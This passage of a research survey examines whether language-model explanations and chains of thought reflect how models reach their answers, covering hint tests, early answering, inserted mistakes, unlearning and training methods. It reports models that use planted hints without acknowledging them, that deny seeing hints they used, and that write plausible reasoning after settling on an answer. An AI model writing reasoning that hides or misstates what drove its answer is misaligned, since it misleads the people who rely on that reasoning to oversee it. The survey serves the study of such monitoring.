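| Answerer with the paragraphs, no explainer | 1.0 | – | 64.2 | – |
| Copied sentences | 4.2 | 70.0% | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| SuQA without reinforcement learning | 11.2 | 71.5% | 65.6 | 62.6 |
| SuQA | 12.2 | 72.5% | 67.6 | 63.7 |

SuQA's explanations are much shorter than the copied sentences and about as good or better. The difference in sufficiency is only five questions out of 200, which is too small to show that SuQA's explanations are more sufficient. Its answers are slightly worse, which is odd if its explanations are no less sufficient.

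To find the reason, the researchers examined the correct answers. The baseline answered 151 of the 200 questions correctly, but people had judged the explanation insufficient for 27 of those 151 (18%). For SuQA, the figure was 17 of 145 (12%). The researchers conclude that the answerer partly relies on disconnected reasoning, and that the longer copied sentences give it more words to match. The difference could be chance in a sample of this size, but a stronger answerer showed the same pattern, with 28 of 150 for the baseline and 14 of 134 for SuQA.

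### What "faithful by construction" secures

SuQA's answerer never receives the paragraphs, so it relies on the explanation for information from them, including any mistakes the explainer makes. For a question about which of two games came out first, the explainer wrote that both *Icehouse pieces* and *Kill Doctor Lucky* dated from 1996, but *Icehouse pieces* dated from 1987. Although the explanation is false, a reader can still see what information from the paragraphs the answerer was given.

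The answerer may still use only part of the explanation. One question asks where the descendant of the Red Setter originates. SuQA's explanation gives James Andrew Hanna's nickname and says that the Scotch Collie comes from the highlands of Scotland, without stating how the two are related. Any program that looks for a place name would return Scotland. An answerer could also use only part of a complete derivation, and the 17 correct answers from insufficient explanations suggest that this answerer sometimes does, though it could have recalled some of those answers from its training.

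A more basic problem is that the explainer, which reads the question and all the paragraphs, can choose an answer for reasons its explanation leaves out. Suppose it chooses Portrait Records because that is the only record company it finds in the articles about "Barracuda". It then writes the usual two sentences about the song and the album, and the answerer copies the company's name from them. The answer depends on the explanation, as intended, but the explainer didn't use the album to choose it. SuQA's reward even encourages the explainer to find the answer itself, because an explanation without the correct answer receives no reward.

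Jacovi and Goldberg describe this problem for systems that select words from a text and classify the text from those words. They imagine a review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to select words as people would, so it passes "disappointed" to the classifier, which returns a negative verdict. The system is supposed to select and then predict, but it has predicted, selected and predicted again, and the reader sees only the last two steps.

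Some evidence suggests that models have to work out an answer to explain it. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a classifier to choose the answers to commonsense questions from human explanations alone, and it was right 84.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.5% with explanations from a model that was never trained on the answers, and was 62.0% with explanations from a model that also produced an answer. They argue that a model can't write a useful explanation without at least implicitly predicting the answer it should explain.

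They also question whether an explanation should be sufficient by itself. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. The explanation makes sense alongside the question, but the classifier had to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. Adding the question raised accuracy with human explanations from 84.8% to 90.4%, and from 68.6% to 80.8% on a harder version with five choices. SuQA avoids this problem by giving the question to its answerer.

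The explainer could also signal its verdict through its selection of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a system that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. A classifier can then infer the verdict from the word's position, whatever the word is. To test whether real systems leave such clues, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it predicted one system's verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the system used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

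*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* addresses this problem with a third network, which is trained to predict the verdict from the words left out. The selector is trained to make this network fail, so it has to include the informative words. For a review of a cloudy beer, a version without this network selected ". looks", "no" and "no", while the full version selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Both versions predicted the verdict before selecting any words, which is why the paper calls such a selector "introspective". This is closer to what the 2016 research on images called justification.

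SuQA is less prone to codes because it has to write grammatical, human-like sentences. Still, Inoue and colleagues write that the explainer shows which facts the system used to answer but "does not explain the inference process". Even the first claim is slightly overstated, because the explanation shows which facts the answerer had, and the answerer may not have used them all.

### Explanations that give away the answer

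A derivation that ends with "Little Queen was released by Portrait Records" more or less states the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage, meaning that an observer can tell the model's answer (the label) from the explanation alone. Such leakage is normal, and they estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI.

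They don't regard leakage as a fault, but it complicates a common test of explanations, which is whether they help an observer predict what a model will answer. An explanation can pass by naming the answer and adding nothing else. So Hase and colleagues measure the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that don't. An observer, in practice another language model, predicts the model's answer from the question, then from the question and the explanation. LAS₁ is the resulting gain in accuracy for explanations that leak, and LAS₀ is the gain for the others. The final score gives both groups equal weight:

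LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the explanations raise the observer's correct predictions from 72 to 76, a gain of 5 percentage points. For the other 20, they lower correct predictions from 12 to 11, a loss of 5 points. The explanations seem to help overall, since correct predictions rise from 84 to 87, but the adjusted score is zero because the 5-point gain and the 5-point loss cancel out.

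Hase and colleagues compared four designs on commonsense questions and on e-SNLI. The explainer received only the question in two designs and also received an answer in the other two. The best design wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer and then chose among the answers.

| Design | Commonsense questions | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Explanation for each possible answer, then a choice | 10.3 | 6.7 |
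| Explanation from the question, then an answer | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| One model for both, explanation written with the answer | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| One model for both, explanation written without the answer | −7.1 | −15.8 |

Explainers that received an answer did better in each pairing, as one would expect, because it is easier to argue for a known answer in a way that lets others guess it. For the same reason, the score cannot show that an explanation is faithful. The derivation about *Little Queen* would help an observer predict Portrait Records even if the program had simply recalled the label.

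Leakage also seems to affect people's opinions of explanations. When crowd workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The automatic scores are rough. Hase and colleagues took the language model's place as observer for 600 examples, and their scores for individual explanations correlated at only 0.29 with the model's.

### The direct path from prompt to answer

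CoS-E's own model generates an explanation before choosing an answer, but it doesn't have SuQA's guarantee. GPT writes the explanation from the question and the answer choices. A second model, BERT, then receives both the explanation and the original question and chooses an answer. Rajani and colleagues found that the explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on one version of the questions. On a harder version with five choices, accuracy was slightly lower with the explanations (55.7%) than without them (56.7%).

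BERT clearly used the explanations some of the time. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But BERT could also ignore them. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT's explanation was that a dresser drawer, the correct answer, is the only place to store linens, and BERT still chose a different answer.

A chain of thought has the same structure, except that one language model does both jobs:

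P(e | q, p) × P(a | q, p, e)

The difference from SuQA is the p in the last factor. The question and the paragraphs are still part of the model's input when it reaches its answer, so they can affect the answer directly or through the written steps. After writing the two statements about "Barracuda", a model may take the label's name from the second statement, from the article or from memory. The design doesn't determine how much each route contributes, so researchers have to measure it.

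*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be prevented from going directly from question to answer. The model writes a chain of thought from the question, then answers from that text alone. Training gives the text a higher reward the more probable it makes the correct answer. It also penalizes the model for drifting from its original way of writing, which discourages text that only the model can interpret.

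When asked to add fifteen numbers, Llama 3.1 8B listed them and gave a wrong total before training. After training, it wrote out running totals, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133, which a reader can check one by one. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model that had the same training but could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Answers from the text alone | Answers from the question and the text |
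|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simple arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Closing the path lowered scores only slightly on most tasks, but by 13 points on the exam questions. Viteri and colleagues say their design ensures that the text is sufficient for the answer, but not that it records the model's computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps that lead to it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the text is short and harder problems need the extra computation that writing provides.

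The texts also helped other models predict the answers, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. This is good evidence against a private code, which GPT-2 probably couldn't decode. But a text that states the answer would also help GPT-2, so the result does not show whether the larger model reached the answer through the written steps or before writing them.

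## Whether the stated steps establish the answer

A reader can check a model's written reasoning as an argument using only the question, the evidence, the steps and the answer, without knowing anything about the model's internals. If the evidence supports the steps and the steps lead to the answer, the reasoning justifies the answer. It may still be unfaithful, since a model that recalled the answer can write the same steps.

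### Support, alignment and closure

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, divide this check into three parts. They call the written steps a trace.

- A trace is locally sound if every substantive step follows from the evidence or from earlier steps.
- It is aligned if its steps work toward what the question asks for.
- It is closed if its steps, taken as true, establish the answer that the model submits.

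Each part gets a 1 or a 0. Local soundness, L, is the product of the scores for the individual steps, so a single unsupported step makes it zero. Alignment, A, and closure, C, together give what Chu and colleagues call global sufficiency:

G = A × C

A trace is reliable if L and G are both 1. If L is 1 and G is 0, every step is fine but the trace as a whole does not answer the question.

Their main example asks, "Which film has the director born first, 'Please Give' or 'Moonstruck'?" The model Qwen3-8B wrote five steps, which amount to this:

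1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

The model then answered "Please Give". The trace is sound, because the evidence supports the first four steps and the fifth follows from them. It is also aligned, because all five steps are relevant to the question. But the steps establish *Moonstruck*, not "Please Give", so closure fails. More evidence would not help, since the model had already written down everything needed to answer the question.

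Under the closure requirement, a fact that appears only in the articles cannot fill a gap in the trace, but a false step still counts as a premise. The table gives the "Barracuda" question as an example.

| Steps | Answer | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Barracuda is on Little Queen. Little Queen was released by Mushroom Records. | Mushroom Records | Local soundness |
| Barracuda is a song by Heart. | Heart | Alignment |
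| Barracuda is on Little Queen. | Portrait Records | Closure, because a step is missing |
| Barracuda is on Little Queen. Little Queen was released by Portrait Records. | Mushroom Records | Closure, because the answer departs from the steps |

The answer in the third row is correct, but the trace does not establish it.

### How often good steps fail to support the answer

Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They removed 434 questions that were ambiguous, lacked necessary evidence or had other faults, so that these faults would not be counted as reasoning errors. Most of the removed questions (345) came from MuSiQue. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) then answered the remaining 866 questions, giving 2,598 responses.

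Two people judged each response. They assessed the steps and the alignment before seeing the model's answer, then assessed closure, and saw the reference answer only at the end. They disagreed on almost a third of the responses, mostly about whether a step had support, and another person settled these disagreements.

The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly, but only 73.7% of the responses had a reliable trace. In 313 responses, the trace failed to address the question or to establish the answer, and in 145 of these (46%) every step had support. In 69 of these 145, the steps established the correct answer but the model gave a different one, as in the film example. In another 51, the steps worked toward the wrong target, and in the remaining 25 the reasoning was incomplete.

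In 28 responses, the answer was correct but the trace failed to address the question or establish the answer. Unsupported steps were more common. The evidence for each question allows only one answer, so a response with a reliable trace should always be correct. The models gave 2,114 correct answers and 1,914 reliable traces, so about 200 correct answers had faulty traces. Apart from the 28, these traces each had at least one unsupported step.

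These rates come from fairly small models that had all the necessary evidence and did not use a separate thinking mode. They probably do not apply to the strongest current models or to questions with missing evidence.

### Tools that check only the evidence

Chu and colleagues tested RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, three tools that check whether evidence supports a model's claims. They set each tool's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of reliable traces. The best tool caught 40.8% of traces with an unsupported step, but none caught more than 11.0% of the 145 unreliable traces in which every step had support.

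The low figure is unsurprising because these tools check for unsupported claims. AlignScore checked only the steps and did no better than chance. The other two also checked the answer, but they report the share of supported claims. In the film example, five supported steps and one wrong answer would score about 0.83, which is not low enough to stand out.

Chu and colleagues did better with two tools that are not given the evidence. One checks whether the trace fits the question, and it caught 66.7% of the traces with the wrong target. The other checks whether the trace establishes the answer, and it caught 56.5% of the cases like *Please Give*. Each still missed more than half of the 145 cases overall, so a trace that passes all these checks may still have a gap.

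### Training a model to follow its own steps

Chu and colleagues also developed a training method called E-CLOSURE, which changes one part of an example and trains the model to change its output accordingly. In one example, Ada wrote a work called N and was born in Paris, France. The question asks for a country, and the answer is France. The method uses three kinds of change:

- The evidence now puts Ada's birth in Berlin, Germany. The model should prefer the step that mentions Berlin.
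- The question now asks for a city. The model should prefer the trace that leads to Paris.
- The trace now mentions Berlin, Germany, while the question and the evidence stay the same. The model should prefer the answer "Germany".

Let u be the original input and z the output that fits it, and let u′ and z′ be the changed versions. If ℓ(z | u) is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of z after u, the two preferences are:

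Δ = ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u)

Δ′ = ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′)

Both should be at least 0.5. A model that always preferred "France" would do well on Δ but badly on Δ′. The three kinds of change produce six such values, and the full loss is:

L = L_gen + (1/6) × Σ h(0.5 − Δᵢ)

L_gen is the usual loss for producing the correct trace and answer, and h is close to zero when a preference is well above 0.5.

In the third change, the articles still give Paris as the birthplace, so the model is trained to follow its trace even against the evidence. This ties the answer more closely to the written steps, but it may also make the model more likely to follow a mistaken step. The training does not include writing the Berlin trace when the evidence supports Paris.

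The table gives averages over the three datasets and three models, in percent.

| Training | Correct answer | Trace addresses the question and establishes the answer | Reliable trace | Every step supported, but trace insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 86.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 |
| Correct responses | 87.8 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 10.7 |
| Correct responses to original and changed inputs | 88.7 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 10.4 |
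| The same, plus preferences between whole responses | 90.5 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 11.6 |
| E-CLOSURE | 92.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 6.2 |

Ordinary training improved the answers and the individual steps, but it also roughly doubled the share of traces whose steps were good yet did not establish the answer. E-CLOSURE mostly avoided this increase, though its share, 6.2%, was still slightly higher than that of the untrained models.

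The results on MuSiQue are more worrying. With preferences between whole responses, Qwen3-8B answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, but only 57.1% of its traces addressed the question and established the answer. So at least 16.9% of its responses had a correct answer that the trace did not properly support. With E-CLOSURE, the figures were 81.2% and 72.9%, so at least 8.3% of responses still had this problem.

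The language model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the training examples and also judged these results, so Chu and colleagues had people check 360 responses. These reviewers judged 84.4% of the E-CLOSURE traces reliable, compared with 77.8% for training on original and changed inputs and 81.1% for whole-response preferences. The difference between E-CLOSURE and whole-response preferences could be due to chance.

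In a separate test, Chu and colleagues supplied the traces instead of having the models write them. The E-CLOSURE models always preferred the answer that fitted the supplied trace, but 18–27% of the traces they wrote themselves on MuSiQue were insufficient. A likely reason for the difference is that the supplied traces were complete. Among Qwen3-8B's traces with no unsupported step, the most common problem was missing steps.

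### Rewarding reasoning that uses the evidence

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to reward traces that the evidence supports, and many of them call this property "faithfulness". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the word. In text generation research, it traditionally means that the input supports the output. In reasoning research, it usually means that an explanation reflects the process behind the prediction, as Jacovi and Goldberg use it. "Evidence support" is a clearer name for the traditional sense.

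Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, are explicit that their "faithfulness" is a property of the written trace and not a claim about the model's hidden computation. Their method, CRAFT, has a model write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. The reward has four parts:

- The output has the required format.
- The list of documents is right. An exact match earns 1 and a partial match 0.5.
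- The answer is correct.
- Another language model approves the reasoning. It checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, leads to the answer and makes claims that the documents support.

On MuSiQue, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its traces that the judging model approved from 58.5% to 83.9%. Most of the improvement did not depend on the judge, since training without that part of the reward still reached 51.5% and 82.0%. The judge's contribution was similarly small on the other datasets, at about 1.5 to 2.3 points. The rest of the reward still encouraged the model to cite the right documents.

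A version that wrote only answers reached 50.0% on MuSiQue, so most of the gain there did not require written reasoning. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the full version scored 78.2%, compared with 60.3% for the answer-only version. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned the format but got almost no answers right.

The same model was the judge in both training and evaluation, which could inflate the approval rates. Two people reviewed 500 MuSiQue traces and agreed with its judgments 93% of the time, so a large error on MuSiQue is unlikely.

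In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to Search-R1, one of the search agents from the tests with planted words. They added a small reward when the agent's written thoughts properly used the documents it had just found. On average across seven datasets, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the score for using the documents rose from 60.8% to 69.7%.

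When Zhou and colleagues applied the reward from the start of training, the score for using the documents reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the agent learned to satisfy the reward before it had explored enough ways of finding answers, so they rewarded only correct answers at first and phased in the other reward later.

Too large a reward for support can have a similar effect. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical questions, accuracy rose from 74.6% without such a reward to 75.1% with a moderate one, then fell to 74.1% with the largest. The evidence score kept rising, from 58.7 to 86.2, but the model began to hedge. The differences in accuracy are small, so the results mainly suggest that improving support beyond some point does not necessarily improve the answers.

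Training a model with rewards only for correct answers can make its reasoning worse. In *GRACE* (2026), such training improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered its support score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that also handle images. Under this training, a measure of reliable reasoning peaked at about 51.2% early on and then fell to 47.4%.

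### What a mismatch reveals about the process

If the steps in a trace establish one answer but the model gives another, the trace cannot be a full account of how the model reached its answer. Something other than the stated argument affected the answer, but the mismatch does not show what.

It may have been a slip. *TrAC* (2026) gives the constructed example of a model that solves an equation by writing x − 2 = 8, correctly concludes that x = 10, and then returns 8. The paper proposes adding the words "The final answer is" to the finished trace and having the model answer again. If it now gives 10, it probably copied the wrong number the first time, and the steps may describe most of its computation quite well. The model that answered "Please Give" might have compared the birth years correctly and then picked the wrong title. Or it might have favored that title for an unrelated reason, such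 as its position in the question.

A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, whatever its cause, can signal that the answer is wrong. *CLARity* (2025) found that reasoning and answer agree much less often when the answer is wrong. In the study by Chu and colleagues, 285 of the 313 responses with an insufficient trace (91%) were wrong, compared with 19% of all responses.

When the answer is correct but the trace does not establish it, the model must have used something it did not write down. It may have relied on memory or a shortcut, or it may have done the missing step properly without writing it. For example, a model that writes only "Barracuda is on Little Queen" and answers "Portrait Records" may have read the label in the article, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not false.

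Search-R1's developers trained one version with an added reward for using the right format. It was about as accurate as the original, at 43.6%, but its answer appeared in its last written thought only 15.0% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the original. Zhou and colleagues found that it often just restated what it needed to find, kept searching until it reached the limit, and then answered. For many questions, the agent evidently did not need to write down its conclusion before answering.

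This measure is also a weak test of closure because it only checks whether the words of the answer appear in the thought. The film example would pass, since "Please Give" appears in the third step.

### Why a perfect match settles so little

A trace can lead to its answer because the model wrote the steps to fit it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes models that received a wrong answer and had to write reasoning a student might have used to reach it. In one case, the model correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation for no good reason to get 36. In another, it got 10, then subtracted to reach 4. These traces end at the required answer, so they could pass a check for closure, but checking each step would catch the unjustified change.

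That check works only because the required answers were wrong. If a model starts from a correct answer, it can write true steps that lead to it, and the resulting explanation can pass every check in this section even though the answer came first. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing plausible steps, so open contradictions are not the typical problem.

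*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a simple formal version of this point. Let e₁ be the problem, e₂ the written intermediate step and e₃ the answer. In correct reasoning, the function f₁ turns the problem into the step, f₂ turns the step into the answer, and f does both at once. A model can then produce the answer in two ways:

- stepwise: e₃ = f₂(e₂)
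- skipping the step: e₃ = f(e₁)

A stepwise model uses the step it wrote and a step-skipping model ignores it, but both give the same answer after the same text when that step is correct, that is, when e₂ = f₁(e₁). *RFEval* (2026) therefore requires both a consistent trace and evidence that the reasoning influenced the output.

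## Testing whether the explanation influenced the answer

Changing a written step can reveal whether a model uses it. If the chain of thought about "Barracuda" is edited to name Mushroom Records as the label of *Little Queen*, a model that relies on its steps should answer Mushroom Records, and one that ignores them should still answer Portrait Records. Researchers have made such changes to the question, the written chain and the model's stored knowledge.

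### Adding a hint to the question

In the hint test, researchers ask a model a question once on its own and once with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, they treat the cue as a cause of the switch and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. This method is useful because the researchers add the cue themselves, so they know one cause of the answer.

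Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought contained arguments for the chosen option but no mention of the order.

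Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Also in 2025, Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models denied seeing a hint they had used.

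Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 newer reasoning models that anyone can download on 498 four-option multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, Young picked a wrong option at random and created six hints pointing to it. The sixth only moved the wrong option to first place and rarely worked, so the main results cover the five that added text. These made a model switch to the wrong option in 10,276 cases.

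Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also used a second method, which first searched each chain for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other models then judged the chains that had no match. The overall acknowledgment rate by this method was 82.6%.

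| The hint tells the model that | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| it chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

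The gap for the professor is probably so large because a chain can quote the professor's opinion without relying on it. The judging instructions in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separate these cases by having the judge decide whether the cue influenced the answer, served only as a final check, appeared in the chain but was not followed, or did not appear at all.

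Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the first method and first by the second, so Young's claim that the models' ranking stays stable across the two methods is overstated.

Young reports an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% and 59% in two other studies. Young attributes the difference from the 39% figure to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and it does not measure the share of the model's explanations that are true.

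Users also don't always see the chain. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a final answer that just gives a letter and a short reason would also score zero.

### Making the hint test stricter

A single switch in answer is weak evidence that the hint had an effect. Suppose a model, asked the same question many times, answers A in 60% of runs and B in 20%. Even if the hint has no effect, one run without it and one with it will give A and then B 12% of the time. Young reduced this problem by having the models always pick the most likely token. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) instead runs each question 200 to 500 times with each hint and as many times without one, which shows how much the hint changes the probability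 of each answer.

*CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. It also replaces multiple choice with open-ended questions, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

Even a strict hint test checks only one cause. A chain that mentions the hint may include other steps that had no influence on the answer, while a chain that omits this influence may otherwise be accurate. In ordinary use there is no planted hint, so nobody knows what to look for.

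### Cutting off or corrupting the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's chain of thought. They used a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's chain of thought multiplies the two figures and reaches the correct answer, 7.2%.

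In **early answering**, researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after the full chain, it did not need the rest to reach that answer.

In the **inserted mistakes** test, another model rewrote one sentence of the explanation to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In the TV example, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using the explanation.

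Each test's score in the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain. A score of zero means no answers changed.

| Questions | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
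| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended most on its chain for algebra, which it could hardly do without one, and least for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but barely improved accuracy. Larger models depended less on their chains. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one.

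Two further tests looked at other ways the text might mislead. In the first, the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, called **filler tokens**, to see whether a model benefits just from having more text to compute over. The dots did not improve accuracy, but this may not hold for other models, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use filler tokens did benefit from them. In the second test, the researchers reworded the chain. This did not lower accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

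An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in any of these tests. If the model can answer without the chain, the chain was unnecessary, but it may still describe how the model reached its answer. When a test inserts a mistake into the chain, the model may also correct it without writing the correction down. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that first gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13.

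A changed answer is better evidence that the text matters, but the answer may change because the edited chain looks unlike anything the model would write, rather than because the step was important.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested early answering with 100 school mathematics problems on models current in January 2026. Mehta asked for only the number and compared it with the answer at the end of a chain. The two differed for 54% of GPT-5.2's chains, 44% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 26% of Gemini 3 Flash's. This suggests that strong models still use the written steps for some fairly simple arithmetic.

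These numbers may be unreliable. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, the figure for Claude rose from 27% to 89%. Each chain was tested separately in the same way, so sampling more should not change the average much. GPT-5.2 and Claude also solved only 78% of the problems with a single chain, which is low for models of their strength. The software may have cut off or misread some of the answers.

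### Removing a step from the model's memory

Deleting "Little Queen was released by Portrait Records" from a chain does not delete it from the model, which may still know it from training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore edited the models' parameters:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly, and again after writing a chain. The researchers keep the question only if both answers agree.
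2. They take one sentence of the chain and train the model until the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers become less likely. They change only weights that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. They check that the model still answers 20 other questions as before.
4. They ask the original question again, without a chain.

A chain counts as faithful if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Across four small models and four datasets, this happened for 22% to 71% of chains. Inserting mistakes changed the answer for 16% to 65% of chains, and for fewer chains than removal did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Removal seems to have had little effect on other questions, whose answers stayed the same at least 94.8% of the time on average.

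Tutek and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on faithfulness. When the answer does not change, the chain may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. They also found that answers changed more often where the unlearning was stronger (a correlation of 0.935), and took this to suggest that the chains are generally faithful. It could also mean that heavier editing disturbs more answers, whatever the sentence contains.

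A changed answer is less conclusive than they suggest. Suppose a model has memorized that "Barracuda" came out on Portrait Records. Unlearning the sentence about *Little Queen* makes the words "Portrait Records" less likely, and this alone might change the answer, even though the model never used the album to reach it. In one published example, one of the sentences whose removal made the model's answer less likely directly states that answer.

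Tutek and colleagues start their test from questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues, in their early-answering test, take this agreement as a sign that the model wrote the reasoning after it had settled on its answer. Early answering tests whether the model needed the written text, whereas Tutek and colleagues test whether the text expresses knowledge that the model uses, so a chain can easily fail early answering and pass their test.

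### Four requirements for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues set out four properties that a chain needs to be a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else. In their triangle example, a prompt might include the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies 32 from it, without saying so, violates this requirement.
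- **Completeness.** The chain discloses all the critical causes.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as logic or the law.

They call the four properties jointly necessary but don't strictly require soundness, so it is simplest to treat the first three as the requirements for faithfulness. The tests only partly cover these three.

| Test | If the hint appears or the answer changes | If the hint is missing or the answer stays the same |
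|---|---|---|
| Hint | The chain reports this one cause | The chain is incomplete, though its other steps may be accurate |
| Early answering | The missing steps made a difference | The model did not need them, though they may still describe its route |
| Inserted mistake | The model uses the text, or the odd text threw it off | The model ignored the step or silently corrected it |
| Dots instead of the chain | The text made a difference | The model can answer without it |
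| Unlearning a step | The answer depends on knowledge tied to the step's words | The unlearning failed, the model has another route, or the chain is unfaithful |

None of these tests can show that an explanation is complete, because that would require a list of everything that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues note a related limitation in their own work, where they had no independent record of the model's real process to compare with their results.

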